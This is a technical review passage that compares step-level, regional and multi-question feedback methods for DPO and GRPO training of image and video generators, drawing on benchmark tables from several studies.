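A reward model's score can be as coarse as a preference label, since both may cover a whole clip. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes how basic GRPO for flow models applies the finished output's score to every denoising step. *Faster and Better Alignment for Flow Matching Models via Step-aware Advantages* (2026) explains that this is because a half-denoised image usually contains too little clear visual information for an ordinary image scorer.

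Suppose a generator makes four clips and a reward model scores them 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. The mean is 0.55 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so GRPO gives them advantages of 1.4, 0.2, −0.2 and −1.4. Every denoising step of the best clip gets 1.4, including any that left shards hanging in the air. These advantages give more detail than a preference pair, which would use only the best and worst clips and record only their order. But they are relative to the group and don't locate the faults within a clip.

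### Scoring each denoising step

Deng, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DenseGRPO*, found a way to get step-level feedback from an ordinary image scorer. After each denoising step, they finish the image from that point without further randomness and score the result. The step's reward is the change in this score:

$$\Delta R_t=R_{t-1}-R_t$$

Here $t$ counts down to zero as the noise disappears. If the predicted final images score 0.5, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9 at successive points, the three steps between them receive rewards of 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3. Basic GRPO would reinforce all three steps if the finished image scored above the group's average.

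Deng and colleagues argue that sharing one score across all steps misleads training. That seems too strong, because the luck of the other steps largely averages out over many samples. Sharing a score mainly adds noise, so step-level rewards should speed up learning without greatly changing what the model learns. Step-level rewards also helped show that, at the usual level of added randomness, nearly all samples got negative rewards at the late steps, so the researchers adjusted the randomness for each step.

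Diffusion-DPO has the same credit-assignment problem, because it applies one preference label at every noise level. The implicit reward splits into a part for each denoising step, much as it splits into token-level values in text, but the label doesn't show which steps made the preferred output better.

*Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization* (Liang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) compares two images for the prompt "A cat jumps on a dog". The preferred image has a better layout, but the cat's leg merges into the dog's body. The early denoising steps mostly settle the layout, and the later ones fill in detail. Because the image was preferred for its layout, applying that preference to every step also teaches the later steps to reproduce the merged leg.

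Step-by-step preference optimisation (SPO) compares images at each denoising step. From a single noisy image, the generator makes four candidates for the next step. A preference model scores them, and the DPO loss trains the generator on the best and worst. SPO then picks one of the four at random and repeats from there. The two candidates in each pair differ almost only in fine detail, so layout can't affect which one is preferred.

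SPO combines DPO's loss with an explicit scorer and fresh samples. Liang and colleagues built the scorer by fine-tuning the image preference model PickScore on pairs of noisy images, with the noise level as an extra input. Finer feedback can make a model worse if the scorer can't score noisy images accurately. When they used the original PickScore instead, the trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 did worse than the untrained model on three of four automatic measures, including PickScore itself (20.28 against 20.53).

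The focus on detail also has a drawback. On GenEval, which checks whether images contain the right objects in the right numbers and colours, SPO raised Stable Diffusion XL's score from 53.4 to 55.2, while Diffusion-DPO raised it to 59.6.

A developer can obtain step-level preferences without a scorer by training one model on winners and another on losers, then pushing the generator towards the first model's next step and away from the second's. Another version needs no extra training because the frozen reference model predicts the next step twice, once from the original prompt and once from a deliberately degraded prompt.

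### Scorers that read noisy latents

Image generators usually work on latents, which are compressed versions of images, and have already learned to interpret them at every noise level. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) therefore turns a generator into a scorer. Its method, latent preference optimisation (LPO), keeps SPO's loss but uses this scorer in place of SPO's. The table gives results for Stable Diffusion 1.5, with training time in hours on an A100 graphics processor.

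| Training | PickScore | GenEval | Aesthetic score | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.56 | 42.6 | 5.47 | – |
| Diffusion-DPO | 20.99 | 43.8 | 5.60 | 240 |
| SPO | 21.22 | 40.5 | 5.93 | 80 |
| LPO, without the noisiest steps | 21.02 | 44.9 | 5.77 | – |
| LPO, noisiest steps only | 21.54 | 48.3 | 5.85 | – |
| LPO, all steps | 21.69 | 48.4 | 5.95 | 23 |

Most of LPO's benefit comes from the noisiest steps, which SPO leaves out. When Liang and colleagues included those steps in SPO, PickScore fell to 19.77, below the untrained model's score. The noisiest steps determine the image's layout, so feedback on them helps, but only if the scorer can evaluate them.

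Cleaner labels also contributed. In LPO's training data, over 70% of winning images scored below the loser on either aesthetics or match to the prompt. Heavy noise also hides fine detail, so an image that won on detail may no longer look better once noise is added. LPO therefore filters the data, keeping about a third of the pairs. Without the filter, its GenEval score fell from 48.4 to 45.7, still well above SPO's. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) addresses the same problem by having its scorer treat comparisons as less certain as noise increases.

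A latent scorer works only with generators that use the same encoder. A scorer built from Stable Diffusion 1.5 raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 2.1, which shares its encoder, from 48.6 to 56.0. It lowered the score of Stable Diffusion XL, which uses a different encoder, from 49.4 to 40.9.

Mi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models*, applied the idea to video and trained the generator with the scorer's gradients instead of preference pairs. Their scorer uses the first eight blocks of the video model Wan 2.1. They trained it on generated clips of people that annotators rated good or bad on physical plausibility and subject deformation. They left out clips with mixed or borderline ratings.

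In each training step, the generator denoises a clip to a randomly chosen point, and the scorer rates the noisy latent at that point. The gradient passes back through only the last denoising step, and the video is not decoded into pixels. These steps alternate with supervised training on real videos, which limits reward over-optimisation.

The latent scorer was right on 84% of test clips, against 79% for VideoAlign. VideoAlign had not trained on these labels, but the researchers chose the pass mark that worked best for it on the test set. The latent scorer's advantage may depend on having trained on clips from the same generators. When trained only on Wan's output, it was right on 74% of clips from two other generators, while a version trained on those generators' clips was right on 86%.

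Mi and colleagues also compared training the scorer on separate good-or-bad labels with training it on pairs of one good and one bad clip. Average accuracy was 80.1% with separate labels and 79.9% with pairs. Since they made the pairs from the same labels, this suggests that the form of the loss matters little when the information is the same.

In their clearest test of finer feedback, they kept the scorer and generator fixed and varied only which denoising steps received that feedback. The movement columns show the percentage of clips that were not static.

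| Steps trained with the scorer | Movement, own prompts | Movement, VBench | Human anatomy, VBench-2.0 | Average of all measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No post-training | 22.0 | 68.1 | 74.4 | 81.0 |
| None, supervised training only | 44.0 | 62.5 | 84.8 | 84.8 |
| Early third | 51.0 | 48.6 | 78.5 | 82.3 |
| Middle third | 51.0 | 76.4 | 80.9 | 87.0 |
| Late third | 44.0 | 58.3 | 84.1 | 85.0 |
| All | 68.0 | 76.4 | 89.8 | 89.6 |

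Supervised training is the fairest baseline, because every run with the scorer includes it. Compared with that baseline, feedback on the whole process raised the average by 4.8 points, while feedback on the late steps alone added almost nothing and feedback on the early steps alone lowered it. The movement results come from only 100 and 72 prompts, so small differences in them are weak evidence.

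The study doesn't show that scoring latents is better than scoring pixels, because its pixel-based baseline couldn't measure motion. The baseline ran out of memory on full clips, so it scored only the first frame, using PickScore.

### Feedback on parts of an image or clip

DenseDPO's segment labels divide feedback by time. *Mind the Generative Details* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called LocalDPO to divide it by region as well. The winner is a real video. To make the loser, LocalDPO adds heavy noise to that video inside a random closed shape that moves and rotates across the frames, then has the generator fill the shape in again. The two clips have the same content outside the shape, and the method needs neither annotators nor a scorer.

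The loss then compares denoising errors only where the clips differ. If $M$ is 1 inside the damaged region and 0 elsewhere, $|M|$ is the size of that region and $N$ is the size of the whole clip, the change in each clip's error becomes

$$\Delta=\frac{N}{|M|}\Big(\big\|M\odot(\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta)\big\|^2-\big\|M\odot(\epsilon-\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}})\big\|^2\Big)$$

where $\epsilon$ is the true noise, and $\epsilon_\theta$ and $\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the predictions of the trained and reference models. LocalDPO adds this regional loss to the ordinary DPO loss and a small amount of supervised training.

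Huang and colleagues trained three video models on 63,000 real clips. The table shows the results for CogVideoX-2B. The image quality and aesthetics scores come from VBench, and the overall score comes from VideoAlign.

| Pairs | Loss | Image quality | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 0.659 | 0.628 | 7.79 |
| Two generated clips | Whole clip | 0.660 | 0.630 | 7.79 |
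| Real winner, generated loser | Whole clip | 0.658 | 0.629 | 7.78 |
| Real winner, damaged copy as loser | Whole clip, plus supervised | 0.651 | 0.631 | 7.80 |
| Real winner, damaged copy as loser | Regional loss added | 0.708 | 0.650 | 7.86 |

Nearly all of the improvement depends on the regional loss, since with a whole-clip loss the damaged copies worked about as well as ordinary pairs. The paper, however, credits both the damaged copies and the regional loss.

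Part of that improvement may come from how the loss scales the error, rather than from where it is applied. If the damaged region fills a tenth of the clip, $N/|M|$ is 10, so the formula multiplies the error inside the region by ten. Much of the error outside the region would cancel between the two clips anyway, so the regional loss partly resembles ordinary DPO with a much larger beta. However, the regional loss does avoid the problem from the Snap team's blur test, because it excludes any extra denoising error outside the damaged region.

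LocalDPO improved appearance more reliably than movement. VideoAlign's motion score fell from 0.77 to 0.72 on CogVideoX-2B, rose from 1.60 to 1.67 on the larger CogVideoX-5B and stayed the same on Wan 2.1. Appearance may have improved more reliably because the generator learned the textures of real footage, which fills the shape in the winning video of every pair. Twenty participants nevertheless preferred LocalDPO's videos to those from supervised training and ordinary DPO on every criterion, including motion.

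An explicit reward model still returns one number, so the regional information has to come from another source. *Seeing What Matters* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2025) takes it from a separate vision network. Its method, visual preference policy optimisation (ViPO), uses the network's features to estimate how visually important each part of an image is, then multiplies the GRPO advantage by that estimate at each position. If a clip's advantage is 1.4 and the weights are 1.5 for the glass and 0.5 for the wall, the glass gets an advantage of 2.1 and the wall gets 0.7.

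These weights are higher for whatever stands out, whether it is good or bad. Shards hanging in the air would probably stand out, so if the clip scored above its group's average, ViPO would reinforce them more strongly than ordinary GRPO.

The table shows results for the image model Flux, which Ni and colleagues trained using the scorer HPS v2.1. The baseline is DanceGRPO, an implementation of ordinary GRPO for images and video.

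| Training | HPS v2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.312 | 22.70 | 1.15 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.320 | 22.60 | 1.04 |
| ViPO, equal weights everywhere | 0.304 | 22.20 | 0.95 |
| ViPO, unsmoothed weights | 0.333 | 22.80 | 1.16 |
| ViPO, lightly smoothed weights | 0.306 | 22.48 | 0.95 |
| ViPO, standard smoothing | 0.332 | 22.83 | 1.19 |

Equal weights should in theory reproduce ordinary GRPO, but they did worse than DanceGRPO and even the untrained model. Ni and colleagues attribute this to extra variance from treating each position separately. The smoothing results are also erratic, since light smoothing did much worse than either no smoothing or heavier smoothing. If chance can move HPS v2.1 scores by 0.026, it could also explain ViPO's 0.012 lead over DanceGRPO.

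The video results favour ViPO more clearly. On the 14-billion-parameter Wan 2.1, VideoAlign's motion score was 0.59 before training, 0.86 after DanceGRPO and 1.15 after ViPO. VideoAlign was also the training reward, but the total VBench score, which was not used as a reward, was 80.8 after DanceGRPO and 81.7 after ViPO.

### Asking more questions about a clip

Feedback can also be finer because it covers more qualities. *Diffusion-DRF* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen vision-language model as the scorer, without training it on preferences. A language model breaks each prompt into objects, attributes and actions, and turns these into yes-or-no questions about the clip's match to the prompt, its physics and its visual quality. The vision-language model receives the generated clip, along with a real video with the same caption for questions about physics and visual quality. The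 loss measures the probability that the model assigns to a reference answer to each question, consisting of a yes-or-no verdict and a short explanation.

Training passes the gradient of this loss back through the vision-language model, the video decoder and the last few denoising steps. The explanation makes the target more specific, because the clip has to make a whole description probable as well as the word "yes".

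Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.3-billion-parameter Wan 2.1 and tested it on VBench-2.0, which covers physics, common sense and creativity. They reported the best checkpoint for each of the main methods.

| Source of the gradient | Overall | Creativity | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 53.0 | 53.8 | 48.4 |
| PickScore | 49.6 | 36.0 | 51.1 |
| VideoAlign | 53.6 | 49.6 | 54.3 |
| One question: does the video match? | 53.7 | 52.7 | 55.6 |
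| Detailed answers on match to the prompt | 52.2 | 49.4 | 55.6 |
| Match and visual quality | 53.9 | 52.3 | 54.7 |
| Match, visual quality and physics | 55.4 | 54.6 | 56.9 |

The one-question version isolates the effect of richer feedback fairly well, because it uses the same frozen model and trains through gradients. The full method beat it by 1.7 points. But training on detailed answers about how well the output matched the prompt did worse than training on the single question, so the gain seems to come from covering more qualities. The real videos used for comparison may have helped too.

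The value of the explanations is unclear. The row for questions without explanations matches the row for match and physics on all six published scores, which suggests a copying error. Longer explanations lowered the overall score from 55.4 to 54.3, although the paper describes them as a further improvement.

In a blind comparison on 200 prompts, people judged that the full method's output matched the prompt better than the untrained model's 29% of the time and worse 17% of the time, and they called the rest ties.

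### Changing the route without changing the detail

Finer-grained feedback often helped both direct preference optimisation (DPO) and training with explicit reward models, but most experiments tested it within only one of these approaches. Those that compared the two approaches usually also changed how detailed the feedback was. Liang and colleagues' tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5 come closest to separating the effect of the approach from the effect of the detail. They compared SPO with D3PO and DDPO, training all three on the same 4,000 prompts. D3PO and DDPO both used PickScore to judge whole images, but D3PO applies the DPO loss to pairs of newly generated images, while DDPO uses reinforcement learning on the scores.

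| Training | Form of feedback | Applies to | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 20.53 | −0.16 | 5.37 |
| D3PO | Pair | Whole image | 20.76 | −0.12 | 5.53 |
| DDPO | Score | Whole image | 21.06 | 0.08 | 5.59 |
| SPO | Pair | One step | 21.43 | 0.17 | 5.89 |

With feedback on whole images, training on scores (DDPO) beat training on pairs (D3PO). SPO's move from whole images to single denoising steps made a bigger difference, even though it still used pairs. SPO also had a scorer adapted to noisy images, so the finer feedback may not explain its entire lead. Because all three methods used an explicit scorer, comparing D3PO with DDPO tests whether to train the generator on scores or pairs, not whether a developer needs a reward model.

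For video, Wang and colleagues' whole-clip baselines gave nearly equal results, with overall scores of 50.3 for Flow-DPO and 50.6 for Flow-GRPO.

None of these studies trains models by both routes on the same step-level feedback. SPO would make that comparison easy, because its scorer already rates four candidates at every step. One run could train on the best and worst candidates, as SPO does now, and another could turn all four scores into GRPO advantages.

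## Side-by-side training comparisons

Published comparisons of DPO with reward-based training are often not controlled, because they change several things at once: whether the outputs are freshly generated, how many outputs each method learns from, who judges them, and how much computing time each method uses.

In most image and video studies, a reward model also labels the pairs used for DPO. These studies therefore test how best to use a reward model and don't show whether the developer needs one.

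Five studies come closest to a controlled comparison. *Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT* (Tong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO with GRPO on a model that generates images token by token. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapted GRPO to flow models and tested it against several alternatives. *Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Direct Group Preference Optimization* (DGPO, 2025) and *GDRO* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) both extended the DPO loss from pairs to groups. The VideoReward paper (Liu and colleagues) used VideoReward to compare three ways of training a video generator.

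| Study | Methods | Held fixed | Still different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | DPO, GRPO | Prompts, scorer, images per prompt, computing time | Freshness of the images, how many of them each method uses |
| Liu and colleagues (Flow-GRPO) | GRPO, DPO, reward-weighted regression, supervised | Scorer, images per prompt | How often fresh images arrive, how many each method uses |
| *Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Direct Group Preference Optimization* | DPO and DGPO, each offline and online | Scorer, task | Freshness or use of the scores, one at a time |
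| Wang and colleagues (GDRO) | GDRO, DPO, two forms of GRPO | Scorer, prompts | Freshness, group size, learning rate |
| Liu and colleagues (VideoReward) | DPO, reward-weighted regression, supervised | Scorer, fixed set of videos | The loss (no reinforcement learning) |

### Language models

In the earliest comparison, by Rafailov and colleagues in 2023, DPO's summaries of forum posts beat the reference summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting.

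In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), Xu, Fu and colleagues found that carefully tuned PPO beat DPO in dialogue and competitive programming. DPO did badly when its preference pairs were unlike the model's own outputs. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), Ivison, Wang and colleagues varied the training algorithm, preference data and reward model separately. PPO beat DPO by up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general tests, but better preference data made a larger difference, improving instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%. Better reward models improved mathematics by up to 5% but other abilities very little.

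In these studies, PPO trained on fresh outputs, while the main DPO runs used a fixed dataset. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) tested how much that matters by running DPO on answers from a copy of the model and varying how often the copy was updated, from never to every training step. Fully online DPO performed about as well as GRPO, and both did much better than offline DPO. Fresh outputs therefore seem to account for most of GRPO's advantage over offline DPO in language models.

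Online training also needs a model that sometimes succeeds. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared methods on school mathematics. With a model of 0.5 billion parameters, a variant of GRPO, an online method, scored 32.5%, slightly below the best offline method, while using 46 times the compute. With 1.5 billion parameters, the GRPO variant scored 58.0%, against 54.4% for supervised training and 49.8% for DPO, because the larger model produced enough correct solutions for training to reinforce. Changing the DPO loss made little difference. Of 20 variants, each run five times, only one differed significantly from the original, and it performed worse.

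### What each method does with the same scores

The similar results of online DPO and GRPO are less surprising once their updates are side by side. *LaViDa-R1* (2026), which trains a model of text and images, shows that both have the form

$$\text{update}\;\propto\;\sum_i w_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

where the weight $w_i$ determines whether training makes output $y_i$ more or less probable, and how strongly. Take the four falling-glass clips from earlier, with scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. The table gives the weights under GRPO, DPO and the two other methods in the Flow-GRPO study. Supervised fine-tuning here copies the best clip, and reward-weighted regression copies every clip in proportion to the exponential of its score.

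| Method | Clip at 0.9 | Clip at 0.6 | Clip at 0.5 | Clip at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| DPO | $+c$ | 0 | 0 | $-c$ |
| GRPO | 1.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −1.4 |

Reward-weighted regression has no negative weights, so it never pushes the generator away from a bad clip. With scores this close together, the worst clip gets half as much weight as the best.

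DPO treats the highest- and lowest-scoring clips in a group the same way GRPO does, but it doesn't use the clips in between, which would be 22 of the clips in a group of 24. DPO's weight $c$ shrinks as the generator learns to separate the two clips. GRPO computes new weights for each group, and they don't shrink in this way.

Image and video models add another difference: GRPO adjusts the denoising steps that actually produced a clip, while Diffusion-DPO only approximates them.

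### DPO and GRPO on an equal budget

Tong and colleagues' experiment avoids the denoising approximation. Their model, Janus-Pro, generates images token by token, the way a language model generates text, so DPO can use exact probabilities.

The comparison used 5,600 training prompts from T2I-CompBench, a benchmark of detailed scenes with several objects. GRPO generated four new images per prompt during training. For DPO, the starting model generated four images per prompt in advance, and a scorer picked the best and worst. With HPS as the scorer, computing time was nearly equal, at 2.99 hours for DPO and 2.92 for GRPO.

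They tested the trained models on T2I-CompBench and on GenEval, whose short prompts begin "a photo of". GenEval was outside the training domain.

| Scorer | T2I-CompBench, GRPO | T2I-CompBench, DPO | GenEval, GRPO | GenEval, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.56 | 38.56 | 78.04 | 78.04 |
| HPS | 50.49 | 53.90 | 79.18 | 77.31 |
| ImageReward | 49.76 | 55.67 | 79.26 | 77.67 |
| UnifiedReward | 48.01 | 53.91 | 80.99 | 80.03 |
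| Fine-tuned vision-language scorer | 53.11 | 55.10 | – | – |
| T2I-CompBench's own measures | 50.01 | 57.81 | 79.44 | 78.86 |

DPO did better in the training domain with every scorer. Tong and colleagues report an average relative lead of 11.53%, but the scores in their table give an average lead of about 5 points, or 10%, across all five scorers.

The last row is the most informative because the training score was also the test measure. GRPO still trailed by 7.8 points, so errors in the scorer can't explain its deficit. According to Shi and colleagues' theory, no method beats maximising a correct score directly if the penalty for drift is ignored. GRPO therefore probably trailed because it hadn't trained for long enough or because a stronger drift penalty held it back.

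On GenEval, GRPO led DPO by about 1.25 points on average, and two of the four DPO models scored lower than the untrained model. That lead could be due to chance, since doubling GRPO's training prompts raised its score with HPS from 79.18 to 80.28, but tripling them lowered it to 78.21.

DPO and GRPO differ more clearly on individual skills. Averaged over the scorers, DPO raised the score for matching colours to objects from 63.5 to 70.1, and GRPO left it almost unchanged. But DPO lowered the counting score from 54.4 to 49.8, while GRPO raised it to 60.7. DPO seems to have learned the attributes that T2I-CompBench emphasises and lost some ability to count. These results could also arise if DPO had moved the model further from its starting point than GRPO did, which a comparison at equal drift could check.

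The quality of the scorer mattered for both methods. Tong and colleagues used three of the scorers to choose the best of four images from the untrained model. UnifiedReward gave the best GenEval result and HPS the worst, and the models trained with these scorers ranked in the same order under both DPO and GRPO. Choosing among four images scored between 82.1 and 84.5, higher than any of the trained models, but it requires generating four images every time.

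Choosing DPO's preference pair from more candidates helped only up to a point. With HPS, the T2I-CompBench score rose from 53.90 with four candidates to 55.17 with eight, then fell to 52.85 with sixteen. The GenEval score also fell with sixteen, to 75.30. GRPO's T2I-CompBench score kept rising up to groups of sixteen, but reached only 51.99.

### Flow-GRPO and longer training

Flow-GRPO gives a flow model the randomness that GRPO needs by adding noise at each step, and corrects the velocity to compensate:

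$$dx_t=\Big[v_\theta+\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t+(1-t)v_\theta\big)\Big]dt+\sigma_t\,dw$$

Here $x_t$ is the partly denoised image, $v_\theta$ the predicted velocity, $\sigma_t$ the amount of added randomness and $dw$ the random noise. In theory, the correction leaves the distribution of images at every noise level unchanged. The result of each step now follows a Gaussian distribution around the predicted result, so GRPO can compute the probabilities it needs.

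The method trains on images made in 10 steps, although the finished model uses 40. The 10-step images have visible faults, but GRPO only compares them with one another. Training this way reached the same reward more than four times faster.

On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Flow-GRPO raised the GenEval score from 63% to 95% and the accuracy of text rendered in images from 59% to 92%. Liu and colleagues compared Flow-GRPO with supervised fine-tuning, reward-weighted regression and DPO, using groups of the same size and the update rules described above. They ran each alternative both offline, with images generated by the starting model, and online, with the model that generated the images updated every 40 steps.

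Flow-GRPO's learning curves were well above all the others, both on GenEval and with PickScore as the reward. Online DPO came second, ahead of offline DPO. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO improved during training, but reward-weighted regression did not, which might be expected because it has no negative weights.

The researchers also searched for the best beta for online DPO. Lowering beta did not always help, and training could collapse when beta was very small. The penalty is then so weak that the DPO loss can keep pushing the generator away from the reference model even after it has drifted a long way.

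Flow-GRPO's lead over online DPO could come from using newer images, learning from all 24 images in each group, or not relying on DPO's denoising approximation. The comparison between online and offline DPO is easier to interpret because only the source of the images changed.

Tong and colleagues may have found the opposite ranking because they used short training runs and exact probabilities. Short runs favour methods that improve quickly, and Flow-GRPO improves slowly. In the GDRO study, Flow-GRPO took about 250 GPU hours to reach 85% on GenEval with the image model Flux.

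### Flow-DPO for video

The VideoReward team compared training methods on an internal flow-based video model. They relabelled their training videos with VideoReward, averaging its scores for visual quality, motion and match to the text, rather than using the human labels directly. They also used VideoReward to judge the results, on prompts from VideoGen-Eval. Each percentage below is how often VideoReward scored the trained model's video higher than the original model's, so 50% means no change.

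| Training | Visual quality | Motion | Match to text | VBench total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 83.19 |
| Supervised, winners only | 61.3% | 76.1% | 46.4% | 82.31 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 59.1% | 69.7% | 48.4% | 82.27 |
| Flow-DPO, beta varies with noise | 88.4% | 91.2% | 28.1% | 80.90 |
| Flow-DPO, constant beta | 91.0% | 81.0% | 68.3% | 83.41 |

Flow-DPO with a constant beta was the only method that improved all three qualities and raised the VBench total. When Liu and colleagues trained only for match to the text, Flow-DPO again did best, winning 65.5% of comparisons on these prompts, against 49.5% for reward-weighted regression. All the methods learned from the same scores and a fixed set of videos, so Flow-DPO's lead came from how it used them. The comparison doesn't show whether reinforcement learning would have done better, which Liu and colleagues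 left for future work.

The two DPO rows show how much a small detail of the loss can matter. Converting Diffusion-DPO from noise errors to velocity errors introduces a factor of $(1-t)^2$, where $t$ is the share of noise in the video. The exact derivation therefore replaces beta with

$$\beta_t=\beta(1-t)^2$$

When a video is 90% noise, the effective beta is one-hundredth of its full value, so the generator can drift much further at the noisiest steps. It learned to score well on visual quality and motion while ignoring the prompt. Removing the factor that shrinks beta worked better at every beta the team tried, although the derivation doesn't justify removing it. The researchers suggest that the factor hurt results by making training uneven across noise levels, which all share the same network weights.

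Even with the better version, long Flow-DPO training seriously damaged video quality, so the team trained only a small set of added weights, using a technique called LoRA.

### Using the score only at generation time

An explicit score can also guide a generator without retraining it. Liu and colleagues call their version Flow-NRG, for noisy reward guidance. At each denoising step, they change the velocity to

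$$\tilde v=v-w\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,\nabla r(x_t,x)$$

where $r$ is the score of the partly denoised video $x_t$ for prompt $x$, and $w$ is the strength of the guidance. Generation runs from noise towards data, against the direction of the velocity, so the minus sign moves the video towards a higher score.

The score comes from a small latent scorer that, like the one by Mi and colleagues, reuses early layers of the generator. To train it, the team added the same noise to both videos in each preference pair and assumed that the better video would still be better with the noise added.

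| Weights for visual quality, motion and text | Visual quality | Motion | Match to text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 60.6% | 46.5% | 70.4% |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 66.5% | 63.7% | 60.9% |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 | 68.9% | 67.6% | 53.3% |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 86.4% | 93.2% | 26.7% |

On the same prompts as before, guidance on text alone had a slightly higher win rate for match to the text than Flow-DPO trained on text alone (70.4% against 65.5%). Guidance also lets a user change how much weight each quality gets for each video, which a DPO-trained generator doesn't allow. But none of these guidance settings improved all three qualities as much as Flow-DPO did, and guidance requires computing the scorer's gradient throughout generation.

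### A physics scorer that selects DPO pairs

None of these experiments focused specifically on physics, but in *PhysCorr*, Wang, Wang and Li (2025) trained a physics reward model and used it to select pairs for DPO. They generated four videos for each of 108 prompts, a third of which were physically demanding, and used each prompt's highest- and lowest-scoring videos as the winner and loser.

The reward model combines two measures. One compares the visual features of consecutive frames, on the assumption that an object's shape and texture should not change between them. The other uses a small vision-language model's answers to two questions about the mechanics of the scene. A wrong answer to the easier question scores 0, a correct answer to only that question scores 0.5, and correct answers to both score 1. The researchers weighted the two measures to fit human ratings of ten videos for each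 of 300 prompts.

A weakness of the frame comparison is that a frozen video gets a perfect score. The questions about mechanics may offset this, and the trained generators' videos did not freeze. VBench's movement score fell from 42.5 to 41.7 for VideoCrafter2 and rose from 94.4 to 94.8 for Wan 2.1.

The method also weights the DPO loss. The paper says this gives more weight to pairs with a large difference in score, but the formula gives more weight to pairs whose two scores are rare. A pair with a large difference in score gets little extra weight if both scores are common.

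| VBench-2.0 measure | VideoCrafter2 before | VideoCrafter2 after | Wan 2.1 before | Wan 2.1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanics | 65.6 | 67.1 | 60.9 | 62.6 |
| Heat and changes of state | 59.2 | 59.9 | 47.4 | 47.6 |
| Materials | 42.3 | 43.1 | 62.5 | 61.7 |
| Plausible motion | 17.2 | 22.4 | 21.4 | 24.5 |

Most of the changes are under 2 points. The largest is 5.2 points on plausible motion for VideoCrafter2, which the paper reports as a 30% improvement. Both scores match multiples of 1/58, so the gain may be only three more successful videos out of 58.

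PhysCorr shows that a small physics scorer can provide usable DPO pairs. It does not show that making pairs is the best use of the scorer, because Wang and colleagues did not also train a generator on the same physics scores with reinforcement learning.

### Comparisons on video in 2026

Recent video studies mostly compare DPO methods with each other or explicit-reward methods with each other. *Diffusion-APO* (2026) compares a new version of DPO with standard DPO on Wan models, arguing that video still lacks robust reward models. *TeleBoost* (2026) applies GRPO and then DPO to the same model, so DPO starts from a model already trained with GRPO. The closest to a direct comparison is in *Diffusion-DRF*, where the Flow-DPO and Flow-GRPO baselines scored almost the same. There still seems to be no comparison of the two approaches that uses the same video model, scorer and target property, such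 as physics.

The result of comparing DPO with reinforcement learning would depend heavily on which reinforcement learning algorithm was used, and could also depend on when training stopped. *Routing Policy Optimization for Online Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained one version of Wan 2.2 with three algorithms and the same scorer, HPSv3. Over 50 training steps, the paper's new algorithm raised the reward on its training samples from about 5.4 to 8.2, while Flow-GRPO collapsed and then recovered, and DanceGRPO gained nothing. With more training, Flow-GRPO overtook the new algorithm.

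The scorer can matter just as much. In a study of personalised reward models, Wang and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter Wan 2.1 with GRPO, comparing several scorers. Their own scorer raised the model's VBench movement score from 58.6 to 70.8, while VideoReward and another scorer lowered it.

### Fresh samples or graded scores

The DGPO study separates the two causes best. DGPO keeps the DPO loss but applies it to a whole group. With $A_i$ for the GRPO advantage of image $i$, and $s_\theta$ for its implicit reward, the basic loss is

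$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DGPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\sum_i A_i\,s_\theta(x,y_i)\Big)$$

For the four clips, the sum is $1.4s_1+0.2s_2-0.2s_3-1.4s_4$. The advantages add up to zero, so the normalising term $Z(x)$ cancels, as it does for a pair. Because the method needs no probabilities for individual denoising steps, it can use ordinary deterministic sampling.

*Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Direct Group Preference Optimization* compares DPO and DGPO for training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to write text, using either fixed images (offline) or fresh ones (online). DGPO clearly beat DPO in both settings, so using all the scores helped even when the images were equally fresh. Online DGPO also clearly beat offline DGPO, so fresh images helped even with the same loss. The paper shows the four runs as curves without final figures, so it is hard to say which effect was larger.

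DGPO also scored slightly higher than Flow-GRPO on text accuracy (96% against 92%) and GenEval (97% against 95%), and it trained about 20 times faster. A loss derived from DPO can therefore reach this level without reinforcement learning if it has fresh images and a score for each one.

GDRO goes further and uses no fresh images. It divides the scores in a group by a temperature, applies a softmax to get target probabilities, and trains the implicit rewards to match them. At its temperature of 0.05, two images scored 0.55 and 0.50 get targets of 73% and 27%, while with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 the better image gets nearly 100%. The method then removes the best image and repeats the process for the rest. An extra term keeps the best image from becoming less probable.

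Wang and colleagues generated 16 images per prompt in advance and trained Flux on groups of six. The table compares this method with DPO and Flow-GRPO.

| Training | Images | Text accuracy | GPU hours | GenEval | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.4% | – | 61.8% | – |
| DPO, near collapse | Fixed pairs | 81.6% | – | 64.9% | – |
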